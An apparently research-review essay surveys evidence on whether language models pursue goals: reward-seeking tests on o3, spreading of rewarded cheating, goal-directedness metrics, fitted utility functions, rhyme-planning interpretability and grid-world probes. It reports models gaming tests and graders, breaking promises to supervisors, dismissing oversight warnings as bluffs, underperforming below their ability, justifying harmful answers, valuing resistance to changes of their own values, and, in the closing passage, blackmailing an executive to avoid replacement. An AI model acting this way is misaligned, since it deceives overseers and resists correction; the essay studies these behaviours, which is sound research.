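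Turner also says he had not yet analysed training that starts from a language model. The robot example is a poor guide to that case, because a language model has read about graders, unit tests and reward before reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore write in an early attempt that hidden tests probably check for a certain function. If the attempt scores well, training will make that kind of reasoning more likely.

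By Turner's definition, a reward optimiser must reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, doesn't by itself meet this definition. A coding agent that edits a failing test may be trying to make the tests pass, not to increase the reward that the training program then calculates.

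### Testing for reward-seeking

An agent that wants to please the grader and one that wants to help the user behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which OpenAI's grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while the company's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party preferred, so they gave the models no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

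The researchers applied this to saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish a coding task. A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

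Højmark and colleagues also used preferences unrelated to ethics or to whether a program works, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the late version favored the grader's preferences over those of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law more strongly than the early version did. Its choices in conflicts between the other parties changed much less. This is the strongest evidence that training on results can make a model more responsive to cues about what earns reward, because a general increase in obedience would have affected its choices in all the conflicts.

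The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its behavior depends on what it believes about the grader, which is a weaker condition than Turner's. In the promise test, breaking the promise also completes the task, so the result doesn't show that the model would give up the task for reward. A model might also satisfy the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

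*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test, in which the prompt gives an instruction but hints that a different answer will score better. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model. It sometimes did so even when the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning, dismissing the warning as a bluff. One commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term aim would not expose itself so readily. The post's author replied that the model had not yet had any safety training, so it had no reason to hide such behaviour, and that researchers cannot currently tell which motive explains it.

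The models' written reasoning does not settle the question either. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that, during the same run, the model increasingly reasoned about grading and oversight that the task never mentioned. In one environment this happened even though the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same. After safety training, such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts in a test about falsifying records, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in one with an impossible coding task. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model changed its reasons in the first test or just stopped writing them down.

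*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* reports practically no cheating in its author's almost daily programming with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that cheated often in outside tests. The essay distinguishes "flexible reward-pursuit", which adapts to whatever a grader seems to want, from "reward-instilled reflexes", which persist even when they no longer help. A chatbot's stock phrases look like reflexes, since a system pursuing the user's approval would drop them once the user complained. In the comments, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's work counters that models regularly cheat in everyday coding too. One person's experience is weak evidence, but a model could well pursue reward in tasks that look like its training and rely on habits elsewhere.

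### What spreads from rewarded cheating

If a grader mistakenly rewards cheating, the effects can extend beyond the tasks on which the model learned to cheat. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. On short programming problems, using invented documents to change the model's beliefs about the grader shifted the coding style of the original GPT-OSS-120B by an average of 33 percentage points, and that of its cheating version by 86 points. For the second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned more than how to edit tests.

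In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that models that learn to cheat for reward could also behave in misaligned ways in unrelated situations. Højmark and colleagues suggest that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. If so, telling a model during training that the rewarded behaviour is acceptable should help, and they note that this does partly prevent the wider effects. OpenAI ran some of the Anthropic tests on its late version of o3 and found no misaligned answers or malicious persona. But successful cheating had remained very rare in that training run, so the model may have learned too little of it to affect its behaviour elsewhere.

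Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether training a model to have a good character keeps it from learning bad behavior that is rewarded. They trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow a written constitution, which included rules against causing harm and gaming tests, and then rewarded it for breaking those rules. In one experiment, which used coding environments where cheating was possible, the model without the constitution went from cheating on new, impossible coding tasks 3% of the time to 38%. Models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat on such tasks, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the constitution. These models still cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases.

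The other experiment rewarded answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised answers to the same requests in plain language. The original model's rate of harmful answers to the mathematical versions rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. Models with the constitution reached 60% in the same number of steps, but by 120 steps their rate was about the same as the original model's. The original model's behaviour on plain requests barely changed, so it had learned a narrow exception.

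The constitution did affect how the models justified their harmful answers. In 92% of these answers, the models trained on the constitution first reasoned that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as a standard optimisation problem. Putting the constitution back into the prompt did not restore the refusals.

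## How steadily do language models pursue the goals they are given?

A refund agent that sends back the wrong item may have done its best and made a mistake, or it may have skipped a check it could have made. A success rate doesn't distinguish these cases. Arghal and colleagues, who ran the grid-world experiments, warn that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. MEG, the measure based on how well a goal predicts behaviour, has a similar problem, because a clumsy mouse trying to reach the cheese scores lower than a skilful one.

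### Comparing a model with its own best

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

$$GD=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

Here $R$ is the result on a task, $\pi$ is the model's actual policy, $\pi_0$ is a policy that acts at random, and $\pi_c$ is any policy with the same abilities as the model. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 12 cm on average, the model's towers average 15 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 16 cm. The model's score is $(15-12)/(16-12)=0.75$. If the blocks allow a tower of 18 cm, using that height in place of 16 cm would lower the score to 0.5, because the model would be marked down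 for 2 cm it was unable to gain.

In the experiments, each model had three to five simulated blocks, between 5 and 10 cm tall. It could measure them any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. If two blocks are 8 and 8.5 cm tall, comparing one reading of each gives the wrong order about a third of the time. Averaging nine readings of each reduces this to about a tenth, so a model that aims for the tallest tower has a good reason to keep measuring.

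To estimate a model's ability, Everitt and colleagues asked it only to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of this size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. They took the average height of its towers as the height the model would reach if it used its full ability. They used the same approach for three other tasks. In the first, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while the simulator replaced a fifth of its moves with random ones and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia as a distraction. The third added measuring the blocks to all of this.

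Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025 on tasks that included measuring blocks and building towers with them. Most models did worse than their abilities allowed, especially when they had to measure the blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them.

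The length of the task doesn't fully explain this, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one long conversation than when they were given the whole task at once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it stayed well below its estimated ability.

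The ability estimate assumes that a model does its best on the small tasks. But the models also differed in how many readings they took when measuring was their only job, and Everitt and colleagues treat that number as another sign of goal-directedness. A model that stops early in both settings will seem less able than it is, so its goal-directedness score will be too high.

Newer models have replaced all eight, and the experiments left out reasoning models, which often invented the simulator's replies. More recent evidence is less direct. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. Some prompts ended with an appeal to make a real effort. Other language models then compared pairs of texts without seeing how the prompts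 differed. They preferred the text written after the appeal 77% of the time, and the improvement was clear in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The models could evidently do better than they did by default. Length may explain part of the gain, since the appeal added about 66 words to the incident reports and the judges tended to favour longer texts.

### When models choose their own goals

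Unlike these experiments, which tell the model what to aim for, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose its own goals. It uses a game that 175 people had played in an earlier study. On each of 144 turns, the player picks one of six potions and guesses its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. The game then shows whether the recipe worked. After the last turn, the player takes a surprise test on all six potions. People earned nothing extra for learning the recipes.

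Five models played a text version 50 times each. Researchers had fine-tuned one of them, Centaur, on psychology experiments to imitate human choices. The averages were as follows.

| Player | Correct recipes during free choice | Correct recipes in the surprise test | Turns repeating the previous potion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
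| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |

In the potion game, people tended to work out the recipes gradually and then rehearse them in turn. GPT-5 usually found one recipe that worked and kept using it. Its median test score was 17%, about what a player who knows one of the six recipes would get. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the instructions only described a game about creating potions and didn't mention learning every recipe. A player who thinks the goal is to fill flasks has no reason to try a second recipe. GPT-5 may therefore have pursued its goal quite steadily and differed from people mainly in which goal it chose.

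Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated its choices just as often, but in at least half of its runs its success rate over 144 turns was about zero. No potion has more than 24 possible recipes, so a player who sticks to one potion and never repeats a failed guess will find the recipe within 24 turns. Claude kept the same goal but didn't change its methods when they failed, which is poor evidence that it was pursuing that goal. When the researchers replaced potions with acrobatic moves but kept the structure of the game, its success rate rose to 45%, so how purposeful the model looked depended on the story around the task.

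Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its success rate to 99%, but the model still repeated the same potion almost every time. A newer model, GPT-5.4, played the original game through a web browser. It repeated the previous potion on 84% of turns and often kept using recipes that had already failed.

Persistence can also make a goal harder to reach. In a second game, players filled nets with crabs, fish or octopuses, and lost their current catch if they switched to another animal. People tend to stay with an animal after switching has become the better option. GPT-5 did this more than people, and filled 36.7 nets on average, while people filled 38.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each of those. Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people and filled 39.0 nets.

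### Fitting a utility function to choices

A model might behave inconsistently in one game and still have stable preferences about the world. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500. One pair was saving a child from a terminal illness and saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options.

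They then looked for a utility function that would account for the choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, they treated the utility of each outcome as varying around an average $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 73% of the time. A function that also predicts choices left out of the fitting is evidence that the preferences fit together.

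The fitted utility functions predicted such choices better for larger models. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. In the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples were circular. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

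Their most disturbing results concern the value of lives. They modeled the utility of saving $N$ lives in a country as $a\ln N+b$, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. The logarithm makes such ratios sensitive to small differences in utility. If two countries have the same $a$, the ratio is $e^{(b_2-b_1)/a}$, so a gap in $b$ of 2.3 times $a$ produces a tenfold difference.

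### Do the preferences survive a different question?

To test whether their wording had produced the preferences, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed. But when the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format offers no neutral answer, and point out that averaging over both orders makes the utility functions fit better. But averaging would also cancel out a simple habit of choosing one letter, so the better fit doesn't show that the habit expresses indifference.

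Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that GPT-4o no longer valued lives in some countries above lives in others when it could choose a neutral answer. They also found that reversing a survey's answer scale, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 models, when asked about their preferences, answered "equal preference" or "depends" between 48.2% and 100% of the time when they were allowed to.

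A model may answer neutrally because it has only a slight leaning, which a forced choice exaggerates, or because post-training taught it that neutrality is the proper answer to a question about whose life matters more. Mazeika and colleagues favour something like the second explanation, noting that GPT-4o may deny such preferences if asked outright. Indifference alone wouldn't explain their result, since an indifferent model should favour neither option once they average over both orders. But a leaning that disappears when the model can decline to choose would matter mostly in decisions where it can't decline.

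*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' preferences change with the task they are doing. Five models chose between 50 outcomes, either with no stated purpose or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings stayed very similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, because every model put curing Alzheimer's disease far above nuclear war. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, but for none when it was writing a news article.

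These shifts were much larger than those from rephrasing. In a related experiment on attitudes to countries, changing the task significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of comparisons, against 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature. Trhlik and colleagues also report that the ratio between two outcomes' utilities varied by a factor of 2.47 in the median case. This is weaker evidence, because such ratios become unstable when one utility is near zero, and Mazeika and colleagues calculated their exchange rates differently. The models may also have been guessing what a user would want in a school essay. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a change in the model's own preferences.

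In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a utility function fitted to a fixed set of choices proves little unless the preferences extend to new cases. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable. For example, an outcome about treating a disease might range from slight relief to a complete cure. A model that prefers slight relief to some unrelated outcome should also prefer the cure to it. They had the model choose between each version and 30 other outcomes, then checked whether it chose each version at least as often as the next less desirable one.

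On average, only 59.5% of the series passed, with pass rates ranging from 10.1% for a base model to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The models could recognise the better version, choosing it 97% of the time when they compared two versions directly. Reasoning raised the pass rate of the smallest GPT-5.4 model from 25.3% to 58.2%, but lowered that of GLM-4.5. Size helped less, and GPT-5.4 did worse than its "mini" version with or without reasoning.

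The test is strict because one small dip fails a whole series, though most series rose overall. It's also lenient, because a model that gives the same answer at all seven steps passes even though it didn't respond to any of the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6's choices changed unusually little from step to step, so its high score may partly reflect insensitivity to the improvements rather than coherence.

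### Do preferences affect how well a model works?

A preference could be stable and still have no influence on a model's work. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models. They fitted utilities to each model's choices, and these utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then told the model that if its essay won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked high in some trials and low in others. Judges preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit.

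The judges could detect differences in effort, as the appeals for better work had shown. But most of the prizes were the saved lives of different people or animals, so even the less favoured prize was usually a good cause, and a conscientious writer might work equally hard for either. When the researchers instead made winning benefit a harmful cause, the models wrote worse than they did with no cause at all, and judges preferred the text written for the harmful cause only 40.5% of the time. So consequences described in a prompt can affect the quality of a model's work, at least when they are ones that post-training has probably taught the model to oppose.

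Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier experiments in which models' preferences did predict their advice on donations and which requests they refused. The fitted utilities may therefore help predict what a model will recommend, but they are poor predictors of how hard it will work.

### What behaviour alone can establish

Once researchers have specified a goal and estimated a model's abilities, they can measure how fully the model uses those abilities and whether this changes when they alter the wording or add distractions. It's harder to find out why a model falls short. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained their models to give short answers and finish quickly. A model that measures each block once could be trading accuracy for speed, or it could be writing a solution of the usual length for such exercises. Researchers could tell the model that time and length don't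 matter and see whether it measures more. If it did, the first explanation would become more likely, but the model could also be imitating the careful solutions that people tend to write after such an instruction.

The score also depends on which goal the researchers test, a problem Rajcic and Søgaard raise for such measures in general. On the same 144 turns of the potion game, GPT-5 was close to perfect at filling flasks but poor at learning recipes.

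## Do language models plan ahead and represent goals internally?

GPT-5's choices in the potion game don't show why it kept using the same recipe. A representation of full flasks inside the network might have guided each choice, or the network might have tended to repeat whatever had just worked. Researchers who can record and change a network's activations can test such explanations more directly. So far they have mostly looked for something simpler than a goal, namely a word the model has chosen before it writes the words leading up to it.

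### How one token can prepare for another

A language model outputs one token at a time, but it computes much more than that token. At each position in the text, the network passes a long list of numbers through dozens of layers, and a mechanism called attention lets later positions use what was computed at earlier ones. The network can therefore compute something at one token and use it twenty tokens later without outputting it in between.

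Training encourages language models to plan ahead. When a model predicts a late token badly, training also adjusts the earlier calculations that the prediction used. Although prediction training never rewards a token for its consequences, it rewards calculations at one token that improve predictions of later ones.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways an early computation can help with later tokens. In "pre-caching", the network computes something for later use, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. A refund agent would be pre-caching if it worked out the total while writing "Dear customer". In "breadcrumbs", the network computes something that helps predict the next token, and the result happens to help with later ones too. For example, recognising that the customer is angry helps predict both the next word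 and many of the words after it.

To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained some networks with the signal from later errors blocked, so that nothing encouraged them to prepare for later tokens. They first used an artificial task in which the network receives a random number $x_n$ at each step and has to output

$$y_n=\begin{cases}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{with probability } p\\[1mm] x_n & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

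The easiest method is to compute the sine of each number when it arrives and keep it. With $p$ at 0.01, there is a 90% chance that the network will never need a given sine. Normally trained networks computed the sines in advance anyway and had an error of 0.096. With the signal blocked, the error was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

On ordinary text, blocking the signal made much less difference. A small GPT-2 network had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with the signal blocked, compared with 5.33 for a network that couldn't use earlier tokens. The blocked network kept about 94% of the benefit of reading the earlier text. Wu and colleagues concluded that small models mostly leave breadcrumbs, but that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models. The largest model they tested had 2.8 billion weights.

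*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for a later model, Gemma 2. It examines features, which are patterns in the activations that tend to correspond to a recognisable concept. Features that served the next token contributed more to predictions several tokens ahead than features that mainly served later positions. Being able to read upcoming words from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model planned them.

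How far ahead a network prepares also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), networks that generated strings from an artificial grammar mostly computed information about the next few tokens, while networks that had to find a path held much more information about later steps.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) recorded a model's activations after the first line of couplets, which are pairs of rhyming lines, at the line break. They trained a probe to predict the last word of the second line, which was about eight tokens away. It did far better than similar probes predicting words eight tokens ahead in ordinary prose. Those probes did no better than guessing from how common each word is.

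A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, although the task requires no planning. Similarly, a model continuing the words "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin at "Texas", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

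Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions for planning. The model must represent a later word, and this representation must cause it to write that word, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write words that lead up to the later one, which they call backward planning.

To test whether activations cause an output, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. They can suppress a feature, add one that was not active, or use patching, which copies in activations that the model produced while reading a different text. For example, one of Ma and Rui's prompts describes a woman with a sudden sense of "fright", and a second version replaces "fright" with "fear". If a model reads the line with "fright", receives activations from the line with "fear", and then ends the next line with "appear", the copied activations must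 have affected the rhyme.

### A rhyme before the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers trained a second network to break the model's activations down into 30 million features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model had already identified possible rhymes, rather than looking for one only when it reached the last word.

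When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", as Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) recount in *What's the plan?*. When they instead suppressed the feature for the rhyming sound, the line ended in "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*. The change in the middle of the line is better evidence of planning than the change in its last word, because the words "like a starving" prepare the reader for an animal and disappeared when the researchers suppressed "rabbit". The researchers also traced the causes of the word "like" and found that the "rabbit" features had raised its probability.

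In another test on 25 poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended the next line with that word in 70% of cases, often breaking the rhyme. When the first line ended in "light", adding the features for "green" led the model to write "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) points out two limits of the study. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They also did not state how strongly they changed the features, which makes the experiment hard to repeat.

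Anthropic has since found a similar plan in a newer model with a different tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use one network to describe activations in ordinary English and a second that tries to rebuild the activations from the description. At the line break of a couplet, the description for Claude Opus 4.6 included an intention to end with "rabbit". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of the method, notes that it reads only one layer of the network, but also that a different method supported the finding about rhymes.

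### Do other models do the same?

Maar and colleagues ran a simpler experiment on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the end of lines with a target rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activations as it read a new line. In most models, the second line then used the target rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. The words before the rhyme changed too. After a line about a house of "reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B favoured a second line about the house enduring "every trick", but with the added activations it favoured "sun and rain".

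To check whether the words before the rhyme led up to it, the researchers removed the first line and the final word and had the models complete what was left. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. But steering the rhyme by changing a model's activations usually worked at the last word of the first line, and only a few models responded clearly at the line break. Changing the activations at that last word, such as "brick", may amount to editing the first line, and a model that improvised its rhymes would also rhyme with the edited word.

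Ma and Rui distinguished these possibilities by patching all of a model's layers at one position and counting how often the second line used the new rhyme.

| Model | Patching the last word of the first line | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could detect the rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each of the three families, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. In that model, five attention heads, the components that move information between positions, carried the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the line break. Copying only their outputs produced about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. The other models apparently took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line when they needed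 it. Storing it at the line break was largely unnecessary because the first line was always available. The test used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is far too large to be chance.

Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion weights look back in the same way. Near the end of the second line, features that detect that the line is about to end direct attention to the first line, from which the model retrieves the rhyming sound. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced this sound, the largest model used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words it wrote before the rhyme did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original words had. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, the models therefore planned forward but not backward.

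They found clearer planning two tokens ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" rather than "a" if the next word will be "accountant". Features for accounting were active before the article, and suppressing them made "an" less likely. Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" reliably, while the smallest ones always wrote "a". Some models that failed still had the features, and multiplying these by five often corrected the article.

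Maar and colleagues' evidence of backward planning may also come mostly from words close to the rhyme. The words "sun and" make "rain" likely, and a model could write them without planning the whole line. In Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that carried information about the rhyme mainly affected words near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that larger models sometimes prepare a short phrase such as "in the night".

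Jacopin tested even smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights, and found no plan at the line break. When he added a word there, Gemma 2 2B wrote it as the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 attempts. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", opens with the added word and keeps the original rhyme. Patching in the whole line break from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. He thinks this limits where the Anthropic result applies but does not refute it, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger. However, size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B does not use the line break either.

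### A map of the grid

Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B a goal square to reach on a grid, which, unlike a rhyme, is not part of the text the model is writing. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from open spaces to mazes without loops. The researchers made ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and obstacle density, and the model attempted each grid ten times. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest, and its accuracy fell from 100% on open grids to 67% in mazes.

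The model's attraction to useless keys, described earlier, may have made it less likely to reach the goal. On the grid with two equally short paths, it reached the goal in 71% of runs with the useless key and 76% without it, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations just before it began its written reasoning. They trained a probe to predict, from these activations and a square's coordinates, whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The best probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. A simpler, linear probe never exceeded 39%, so the network does not store its map of the grid in a form that is easy to read. The best probe usually recognised the true goal square, but it also labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal. Its single best guess was on average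 less than two squares from the goal, even on the largest grids.

Such a map could explain some of the model's mistakes. For example, the model might step in the wrong direction because it represents the goal one column too far to the left. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe recovered. Some of these matches must be luck, because the model has only four possible moves. Overall, the real grid accounted for the model's moves slightly better than the recovered map did, perhaps because reducing a blurred position to a single square loses information.

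The researchers also trained a probe to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it could not work out later moves from its own earlier guesses. Using activations from before the model's reasoning, the probe got the next move right 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It got the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1%. Random guessing is a low baseline, because moves in a grid often repeat and a probe that detected only the rough direction of the goal would also beat it. Larger probes did not do consistently better, which is some evidence that the probe was reading moves from the activations rather than solving the maze itself.

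After the model had reasoned, just before it gave its move, the probes' accuracy on the map had dropped from 75% to 60%, while their accuracy on the next move had risen to 66.5%. The probes also did better after reasoning on sequences of up to four moves, but worse on longer ones. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the network from representing the whole grid to choosing the next step. The longer plan may also have moved into the written reasoning, which the model can reread instead of holding the plan in the activations at that position.

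The researchers then tried to change the model's moves by patching in activations from a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had found the map had no effect. The moves changed only when they patched every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it outputs a move. Replacing everything the network computes about the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so this result is weak evidence about whether the model uses the map that the probes found. The model may use that map together with copies elsewhere, or it may not use it at all.

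Arghal and colleagues left out grids in which the model could see only nearby squares because it performed so badly on them, walking into walls and heading for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a frontier model at the time, also returned to known dead ends. Both models reasoned almost entirely about the current square and rarely about their past moves, though planning a route would have required remembering them.

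### From a planned word to a goal in the world

The planned rhyme is good evidence that a model can look beyond the next token even though it outputs one token at a time. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a representation of the last word of the line helped select the words leading up to it. But a model can reach this kind of target just by writing. A refund agent could plan to end its message with "your refund has gone through" and carry out that plan even if the payment failed. An agent with the goal of returning the money would have to respond to the failure.

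Models can also learn to plan a sentence without being trained on results. Maar and colleagues found such planning in base models, though it was weaker than in post-trained ones. People who write couplets often choose the rhyme first, so a network that does the same can predict their lines better. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that prediction training puts limited pressure on a model to plan backward, which means choosing earlier words to fit a later one, because the training text supplies "an" before "accountant" even if the model would have written "a". They expect reinforcement learning to add pressure to plan, because a model that learns from its own outputs has to continue from its own mistakes, but they did not test this.

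The goal square in the grid is closer to a goal about the world, because the model has to make moves to reach it and cannot just write its name. But a model could represent where the square is without trying to reach it. To show that an agent's representation of an outcome works as a goal, researchers would have to change the representation and see the agent's actions change to match, including in new situations. For example, if they suppressed a refund agent's representation of the completed refund, the agent should stop looking for another way to pay after the card fails, but still be able to explain what a refund is.

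Researchers have done little work of this kind. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a whole action, such as a refusal or a suggestion, and tracing its causes back through the network, as they did for single words. They think this could reveal a hidden goal that never appears as a particular word in the output.

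## Do agents that break rules to finish a task have goals of their own?

Researchers can't yet trace a whole action back to a goal inside a network, so the argument over whether agents have goals of their own relies mostly on what agents have done. Some of the evidence comes from scenarios researchers wrote, in which a model can keep its goal, or keep running, only by doing something harmful. The rest comes from real incidents in 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' computers during tests. In each case, the agent may have taken its assigned task too far, or it may have had an aim it would have pursued without the task.

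### Blackmail at a fictional company

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, the model manages a fictional company's email and has the goal of promoting American industry. It reads that the company will replace it that afternoon with a model with a different goal, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

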